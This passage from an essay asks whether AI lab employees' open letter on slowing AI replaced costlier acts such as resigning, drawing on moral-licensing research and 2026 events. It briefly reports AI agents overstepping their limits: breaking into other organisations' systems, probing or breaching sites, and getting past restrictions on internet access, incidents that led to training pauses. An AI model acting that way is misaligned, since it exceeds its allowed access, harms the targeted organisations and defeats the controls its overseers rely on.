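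Others spoke publicly under their own names. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI could kill everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reports that Hubinger also replied to Coxon's announcement, saying Coxon was correct and Anthropic had no plan yet. Julie Steele of OpenAI said AI companies needed to slow down, and Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind wrote he was worried AI would kill us all.

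Hubinger, Steele and Kirsch, like Coxon, took further action after signing the July letter. But they are four of more than a thousand signatories, and we know about them because they did something newsworthy.

In the same week, the former OpenAI employee Pamela Mishkin announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, a group that wants to help workers "hold a company to its safety commitments". She told people wondering whether to resign to also ask how they could use their leverage if they stayed. A group like this could make it safer to object, because a company can more easily ignore or punish one engineer than fifty. The announcement alone doesn't show that the group has made objecting safer.

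Between October and December, most of the news about signatories was about executives and Coxon. Newspapers would probably not have reported on an engineer who turned down a project or asked for a transfer, so the lack of such stories is little evidence of how often this happened.

### Ranking the acts by what they cost

These acts range from worrying in private to giving up shares that could have been worth a fortune. Here they are in rough order of personal cost:

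| Act | Likely cost to the person | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Private worry | None | Group chats and private dinners |
| Signature | Little, especially if anonymous or if the employer agrees | The July letter |
| Internal objection | Some goodwill with managers | Staff who urged executives to pause |
| Refusing a task | Promotion, or possibly the job | Rarely visible from outside |
| Moving to other work | Status or pay, but sometimes nothing | Coxon's move from OpenAI to Anthropic |
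| Resigning | Salary and influence inside the company | Coxon; an Anthropic safety researcher who left earlier in 2026 to pursue poetry |
| Giving up equity | Potentially a fortune | Coxon's unvested Anthropic shares |

Which actions are riskiest can depend on the circumstances. An Anthropic employee who signed the July letter was agreeing with her chief executive, whereas Meta had taken no public position. Criticising an employer by name is riskier than signing a letter that the employer has endorsed. WrittenlyHub's *600+ Google and OpenAI Employees Just Signed a Joint Letter* reports that earlier in 2026 Leo Gao accused OpenAI of adding "window dressing" to an agreement on military use of its technology. He still worked at OpenAI when he signed the July letter.

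Resigning is also a smaller sacrifice for someone with vested shares and other job offers than for someone whose visa depends on the job. And a sacrifice isn't necessarily useful. If a safety researcher leaves and a less careful person takes over her work, her resignation may have increased the danger. Coxon has doubts of this kind about his own decision.

Equity became a bigger consideration in November, when Anthropic went public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* reports that the co-founders, several of whom signed the July letter, say they will give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the offering price. *British-born Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark is a multi-billionaire* (Lake, 2026) reports that Clark's pledge is revocable. Even if the founders keep their word, their giving differs from what Coxon did,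 because they can donate the money without changing how Anthropic develops AI. Many other employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027.

### What the companies did

In February 2026, five months before it endorsed the letter, Anthropic dropped a promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor (Semafor, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, 2026). Anthropic could still want a coordinated slowdown, since a company that won't stop alone may be willing to stop along with its rivals. But the old promise bound Anthropic itself, while the letter is a request for help from the government.

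Both companies did halt some of their work in the summer, after their models had broken into other organisations' systems. In July, OpenAI found that its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, had probably attacked the AI company Hugging Face. In August it announced a two-week pause in some of the reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) that prepares its latest models for release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that its largest planned training run of this kind stayed on hold until 28 August. Anthropic's models had breached three organisations during faulty security tests. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the company stopped external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

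In September, OpenAI announced a broader pause covering other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The Press Trust of India, in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), traces the pause to an incident on 20 September in which an agent got past restrictions on its internet access. The Associated Press, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026), links it to incidents earlier in the summer.

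Security incidents came before all of these pauses, so the pauses can't simply be credited to the letter. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack about a week before the letter appeared, so the attack may have led both to more signatures and to the August pauses. Staff had also been urging executives to pause in the weeks before the September incident. Their pressure may have made OpenAI quicker to stop, but the sequence of events doesn't show whether it did.

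The same caution applies to what executives said. Four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei published an essay calling for slower progress, and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported him. But Amodei had already signed the July letter, and Altman had suggested on the day the letter appeared that companies might have to pace AI development. KSAT's *Musk pledges to give a share of his SpaceX company* (2026) lists competition, profit and opposition from President Trump among the obstacles to slowing down.

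Competition law is another obstacle, since rivals that agree to improve their products more slowly may be breaking it. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google have already been sued on those grounds. On 29 September, those four companies, Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a voluntary accord at the White House. Most of its commitments, such as internal controls and outside assessments, add little to what the companies had already promised. They also agreed to meet regularly about safety standards, which could be the most important commitment, according to the newsletter, if it lets them cooperate without fear of being sued. The accord falls well short of the international effort that the letter requested.

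By early December, OpenAI had a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, and Amodei had published a second essay, on what AI legislation should include and what Anthropic had already done on its own. Mowshowitz, in *AI #197*, also reports that OpenAI had published figures on how well its models predict text before further training, and had proposed this as a measure that could help pace frontier AI development. This is a small example of the technical tools the letter asked for and the voluntary work Schulman had hoped companies would do.

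## Do displays of concern by AI staff replace changes in conduct?

As far as anyone outside can tell, most of the people who signed the July letter went back to building the systems they had warned about. Anyone who thinks the letter took the place of something harder needs four premises:

1. Displays of concern, such as signing the letter, cost the person little.
2. They earn her moral standing or relieve her guilt.
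3. As a result, she is less likely to take a costly step, such as refusing a task or resigning, than if she had made no display.
4. She ought to have taken that step.

The first three together describe substitution. The fourth makes it a criticism, since nobody can blame her for skipping a step she didn't owe.

Published critics tend not to claim that displays of concern cause AI staff to leave their conduct unchanged. *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* is the most detailed criticism, written by Turner, a research scientist who left Google DeepMind in June 2026. Turner recalls that in 2018 Google's chief scientist Jeff Dean, Demis Hassabis and other senior employees pledged not to support the development of lethal autonomous weapons. In April 2026 Google agreed to let the US military use its AI, reportedly with fewer restrictions than OpenAI had obtained. Turner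 thinks the honest options for those who had signed the pledge were then to explain how staying was consistent with it, explain why they no longer held it, or quit. Dean left Google in August, several weeks after the essay appeared, but nothing public links his departure to the deal.

Turner complains that people broke a promise. He doesn't claim that Dean would have done more for the cause if he had never made the pledge. The pledge helped Turner, because he could appeal to it when he asked Dean to oppose the deal.

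Nobody seems to have defended all four premises in print, or to have studied moral licensing among engineers or AI company staff. *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes what may be the closest experiment, with 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. The researchers found no evidence that a professional society's code of ethics affected how participants resolved moral dilemmas at work. This is a reason to doubt that statements of principle improve engineers' conduct, but it doesn't suggest that they make it worse.

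### What a signature costs

Nearly a quarter of the launch-day signatories withheld their names, so signing must have seemed to have some drawback. Some may have feared for their careers, and others may have disliked publicity.

Many of those who gave their names probably risked very little. In the comments printed with *Pacing the Frontier*, Teddy Lee of Anthropic wrote that "seat belts and speed limits save lives", which few managers there would object to. Swante Scholz of Google wrote that he worried his own company was contributing to a race that makes catastrophe much more likely. Google had not endorsed the letter, so he took more of a risk.

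The first premise is therefore true of a typical signature but not of every display of concern. Jacob Coxon's resignation is a clear exception, since it was both a public warning and a personal sacrifice.

### Who gives credit for it

Some people gave the signatories credit. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that it was "striking" to see so many staff from different companies agree. Mowshowitz said the letter made him more hopeful that humanity would survive.

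But critics often refuse to give staff credit, for different reasons. Engadget thought the letter futile. When former OpenAI employees published an open letter in 2024, CASMI's *The Open Letter* complained that they had written about non-disclosure agreements instead of the dangers of AI. That seems unfair, since people who have signed such agreements may not be free to describe the dangers. PJ Media (2026) mocked Mrinank Sharma, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic and planned to study poetry, for posing as a moral paragon. If people who resign are met with sneers, their colleagues have no reputational reason to follow them.

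Critics have a better case when a speaker's conduct contradicts their words. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that after OpenAI called for regulation in September, the New York politician Alex Bores pointed to the company's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits. OpenAI replied that it was working on safeguards that governments don't yet require. Whoever is right, it would be unfair to judge the sincerity of an engineer who signed the letter by her employer's lobbying, because she isn't responsible for it.

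A signatory can also do without strangers' approval if her colleagues approve of her. They are the people most likely to see both her signature and what she does next. However, *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect* notes that the observers in its experiments were strangers to the participants, though one other study found licensing among friends. Colleagues who have worked with someone for years already know her well, so one signature probably doesn't change their opinion much.

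The claim about guilt is weaker. The letter blames competition between companies and countries and admits no wrongdoing by its signatories. Signing it also didn't settle Coxon's conscience for long. He told the New York Times, in the report carried by The Irish Times, that his worry grew gradually until "eventually it kind of snapped". But Coxon is the one who quit, and other signatories may have felt untroubled since they signed.

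### Does it make costly acts less likely?

The best evidence for the third premise is that licensing seems stronger when somebody is watching, with an estimated effect of 0.51 after correction for publication bias. The letter was public, and colleagues would notice if a signatory later refused a task or resigned. Rotella and colleagues also report an average effect of 0.53 across five comparisons in which participants had only stated an intention to do something good. Signing a letter is more like stating an intention than writing a flattering story about oneself. But the comparisons included only 553 people, the average isn't corrected for publication bias, and the interval runs from 0.13 to 0.92.

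Even if the audience effect is real, it may be limited to small lapses. Rotella and colleagues don't expect anyone to steal a car after giving to charity, or to ease off so far that others would call them hypocrites. An engineer who signs a warning that AI could kill everyone and then volunteers to speed up the next training run might well look like a hypocrite. Her signature could more easily excuse her from a small task, such as joining a colleague's working group on safety.

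The failed replications are evidence against the third premise, as is the audit in which more findings showed consistency than licensing. These experiments provide little evidence about the months after a signature, when people decide whether to leave a job.

The strength of the charge also depends on how the engineer sees her own work. Before correcting for publication bias, Ferguson and colleagues found licensing mainly when people had a chance to do wrong. That finding gives the charge some support if she thinks it is wrong to train the next model, but almost none if she thinks her job is acceptable and resigning would be admirable but not required. So the charge is most plausible against people who privately agree with the critics about their work.

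Induced hypocrisy is a reason to expect displays of concern to prompt changes in conduct instead. Students who had urged others to use condoms, and then recalled their own lapses, bought more condoms. Critics who remind signatories of their own work might have a similar effect. But the letter didn't advise anyone to stop working, so a signatory who continues hasn't ignored her own advice.

Turner's dealings with Dean fit consistency better than licensing, at least at first. Dean had already spoken out on social media against using AI for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. When Turner asked him to sign a court brief supporting Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon, he agreed, although this meant breaking with his company's position. Turner then wanted him to threaten to resign, but believes he never did. One man's choices prove little, but Dean signed the brief, a larger step than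 his posts, after someone asked him to.

### Was anything more owed?

If an engineer believes her work puts everyone's life at risk, signing a statement of concern doesn't make that work any more permissible, for the same reason that donating to strangers doesn't excuse wronging someone else. The forum post *Do you work at an AI lab?* tells staff to quit immediately and supplies a resignation email to copy.

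One reader replied that he thought AI would probably kill everyone, but that worried staff should stay anyway. He argued that their replacements would be nearly as good at making AI more capable and would care much less about the danger. He also wanted the worried staff to be there on the day when many employees try to persuade their bosses to pause. Ethan Perez, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, wrote alongside his signature that safety teams have to sprint every few months to prevent new risks, and that if he left, his colleagues would have to do it without him.

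The replacement argument is much stronger for Perez than for someone who makes models more capable. If an equally able engineer would take over her work, it makes little difference whether she stays or leaves. She can use the argument to justify not leaving, but it doesn't show that she does any good by staying. To do good there, she has to influence the people around her.

Turner doubts that staff have such influence. He says the Pentagon deal was perhaps the clearest red line that Google's AI project will ever face, and employees who objected won no binding concessions. If they couldn't steer the company then, he asks, when could they? This is a serious objection to staying in order to steer. But it concerns one decision at one company, and Turner admits that Hassabis's presence may have averted something worse. Turner also did things as an employee that would have been hard from outside.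 He had lunch with Dean and got Hassabis to pass his 25-page proposal to senior policy staff, though they never gave him an answer.

Other Google employees reached the same conclusion as Turner. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reports that several have publicly said they resigned over the deal.

Another reader of the forum post objected to its claim that AI staff are deceiving themselves. Telling someone "you already know I'm right" assumes that the right answer is obvious and that she is lying to herself, and both assumptions are often false. The reader compared it to telling an atheist that he secretly believes in God. Critics who say the letter serves to ease guilty consciences make the same mistake if the signatories don't feel guilty.

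An engineer could owe sacrifices other than resigning. Readers of the post also discussed strikes and unions. One thought that strikers would lose their jobs, though a strike might achieve something a year or two later. The author replied that a company couldn't risk the publicity of firing expensive researchers. Someone else worried that a union would care more about salaries than about human survival. Strikes and unions both need many people, so an engineer can't organize either alone.

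### A first step that nobody can take alone

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies as trapped, because none can afford to brake alone. Whether a letter can help depends on what kind of trap it is. Here are some invented scores for one company, where a higher number is better for it:

| | Its rival slows down | Its rival races |
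|---|---|---|
| The company slows down | 3 | 0 |
| It races, in a prisoner's dilemma | 4 | 1 |
| It races, if it only fears being left behind | 2 | 1 |

In a prisoner's dilemma, each AI company does better by racing whatever its rival does, although both would prefer that both slow down. Learning that the rival wants to slow down only makes racing more tempting, so the companies need an agreement that somebody can enforce. But if a company only fears being left behind, it will slow down once it is confident that its rival will too.

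Signatories seem to have had both situations in mind. Jeff Klingner of Google wrote that coordination becomes possible once people in every lab, and in China and the US, see that the others also want to slow down. Seeing this would be enough to reassure companies that only fear being left behind. Saul Reynolds-Haertle of Anthropic wrote that "we can't do this unless everyone does", and that a way to slow down together still has to be built. His view fits the letter's request for governance tools, which companies in a prisoner's dilemma would need.

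The same reasoning applies to individual employees. Suppose an engineer would refuse to work on a dangerous training run if 500 colleagues refused too. It is reasonable for her not to act alone, but she ought to want to know how many others feel as she does. A letter gives her a rough idea, and she would have a better one if its organisers also asked people, in confidence, how many colleagues would have to join them before they refused. The organisers could announce the refusal only once enough people had agreed to it.

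### A thousand signatories: an illustration

We can't determine from the evidence on licensing how many costly acts the letter prevented, but we can use it to illustrate how large the effect might be. This illustration uses effect sizes from the research and an invented number of people.

Suppose 1,000 people sign a letter, and 100 of them would have taken a costly step in the following year without it. Suppose also that people's readiness to take such a step follows a bell curve, and that the 100 who would act are those above a threshold 1.28 standard deviations above the average. If signing lowers everyone's readiness by 0.31 standard deviations, the threshold is 1.59 standard deviations above the new average, and only 56 people would act.

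| Assumed effect of signing | Source of the figure | People who take a costly step |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing, 0.51 | Studies with an audience, corrected for publication bias | 37 |
| Licensing, 0.31 | Blanken and colleagues' average, uncorrected | 56 |
| Licensing, 0.03 | Ferguson and colleagues' average for chances to do good, uncorrected | 95 |
| None | | 100 |
| Consistency, 0.44 | Small requests followed by larger ones, uncorrected | 200 |

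The letter might therefore prevent 63 costly acts or lead to 100 extra ones. The experiments behind these figures mostly gave people a chance to donate a few dollars, cheat a little or volunteer some time, and none required anyone to risk a career. The figure of 200 also assumes that somebody later asks the signatories to do more.

The same effect size makes a larger proportional difference when the costly act is rarer. If only ten of the 1,000 would have resigned, an effect of 0.31 would reduce that number to about four, and an effect of 0.44 in the opposite direction would raise it to about 30.

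### What could outweigh 44 lost acts?

Suppose the licensing estimate of 0.31 is right and all 44 lost acts would have been resignations. By a rough count made when the letter appeared, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's AI lab together employ about 26,000 people, so the 44 are about one employee in 600. If progress depended only on the number of staff, and nobody replaced those who left, their absence would delay the three companies by about 15 hours over a year. A letter that raised the chance of a year-long halt at all three by 1 in 600 would cause the same delay on average.

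That threshold is low, but it assumes the 44 are average employees. If each mattered as much as 50 ordinary colleagues, the letter would have to raise the probability of the halt by about eight percentage points, which would be a large effect for a letter.

The calculation also leaves out the public effect of resignations. After Coxon left, staff at several companies urged executives to pause, and the congressman Ro Khanna called the outcry a wake-up call for Congress. The forty-fourth resignation would attract less attention than the first, but if one of the 44 had revealed a danger her company was hiding, that disclosure alone might have been worth more than the letter.

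It is unclear how much the letter has achieved. In September, Fortune (2026) attributed the training pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic partly to growing staff concern, including the letter, though the security incidents would have been reason enough to pause. Both companies were also reportedly working on more powerful models. In the week Coxon resigned, Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company was willing to slow down alongside its rivals. The letter may have made that easier to say, but Coxon's resignation and the incidents could have had the same effect.

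### Why staying in the job proves so little

Critics often point out that the signatories haven't quit, but this is weak evidence of licensing because most would stay in any case. In the illustration, 900 of the 1,000 would stay if the letter had no effect, 944 if it caused licensing of 0.31, and 800 if it caused consistency. If a critic initially thinks licensing and no effect are equally likely, then learns that one particular signatory hasn't left or taken any other costly step, she should now think licensing about 51% likely.

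She would learn more from the total number of costly acts, but only if she knew how many there would have been without the letter. If 56 signatories took costly action, that could be 44 fewer than would have done so otherwise, or 10 more.

### Signs that would count

The most convincing sign of substitution would be an abandoned plan. Critics would have a good case against an engineer who told friends in June that she would ask to leave the training team, signed the letter in July, and then said she no longer needed to move because the letter had dealt with the problem.

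Failing to name a next step is a much weaker sign that concern has replaced action. In the comments printed with the July letter, signatories mostly explain why coordination matters and say little about what they will do. But they were commenting on a request to the government, and an employee who planned to refuse a task might be wise not to announce it beforehand.

Setting a condition for acting and then changing it once it is met is more suspicious. Suppose the engineer says she will stop work if a model escapes its controls again, but when one does, she says she will stop if somebody gets hurt. Companies have done something similar. Google's principles used to rule out AI for weapons and certain kinds of surveillance. Turner recalls that Hassabis announced the removal of those prohibitions in 2025 and later claimed that the principles had not changed. When Anthropic gave up its promise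 to pause, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute said the company was dropping a "veneer of safety".

People can have good reasons to change their conditions. The engineer may have learned, for example, that the escaped model was harmless. Turner's three options help here because someone who openly says she has changed her mind, and why, is easier to believe than someone who silently lets the date pass. Even if she does let it pass silently, signing may not be the cause, since people who never sign anything also put off hard decisions.

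The last sign is that someone cites her concern as a reason not to act. "I signed the letter, so I've done my part" is what a person drawing on moral credits would think. "I'm staying because I'm worried" is harder to interpret, because people who stay to make AI safer would say the same thing. One can find out by asking what her staying has achieved. A safety researcher may be able to name a flaw she found or a release she delayed. If an engineer has spent the year making models more capable and can't name anything, her concern is probably an excuse, though she might have found another one without the letter.

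### How the next letter could test it

The organisers of the next letter could test whether signing replaces more demanding action, while still letting every employee sign. When employees click to sign, a computer would randomly assign each of them to one of two groups. The first group would get a demanding request before signing, such as joining a named staff committee that negotiates with management and giving it ten hours a month. The second group would get the same request after signing and seeing their names on the public list. If signing makes people feel licensed to do less, a smaller share of the second group will agree.

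If 10% of the first group agree and the true rate in the second is 5.6%, as in the illustration, the test needs about 580 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The total, about 1,160, is slightly more than the number who had signed the July letter by the end of its first day. If signing doubles the rate to 20%, about 200 people in each group would be enough.

This test has two weaknesses. People in the first group have already decided to sign, so the test will understate the effect if a good intention is enough to license them. It also measures only what people agree to in one sitting, so the organisers should count the hours people give as well as their promises.

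An experiment in which both groups have signed within a few months couldn't show whether signing makes people less likely to resign after that. In principle, the organisers could invite only some employees to sign. But suppose one in ten of those invited signs, and 2% of everyone else would take a costly step. The organisers would need about 20,000 people in each group to detect the effect in the illustration, which is more than the three companies employ between them.

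A more practical approach is to survey staff anonymously before the next letter, asking which costly steps they are considering and what would make them take one. Six months later, researchers would ask the same people what they had done and compare signatories with non-signatories who had started with the same plans. The two groups would still differ in ways the survey missed, but the results would show how many people gave up a plan after signing and what reasons they gave.
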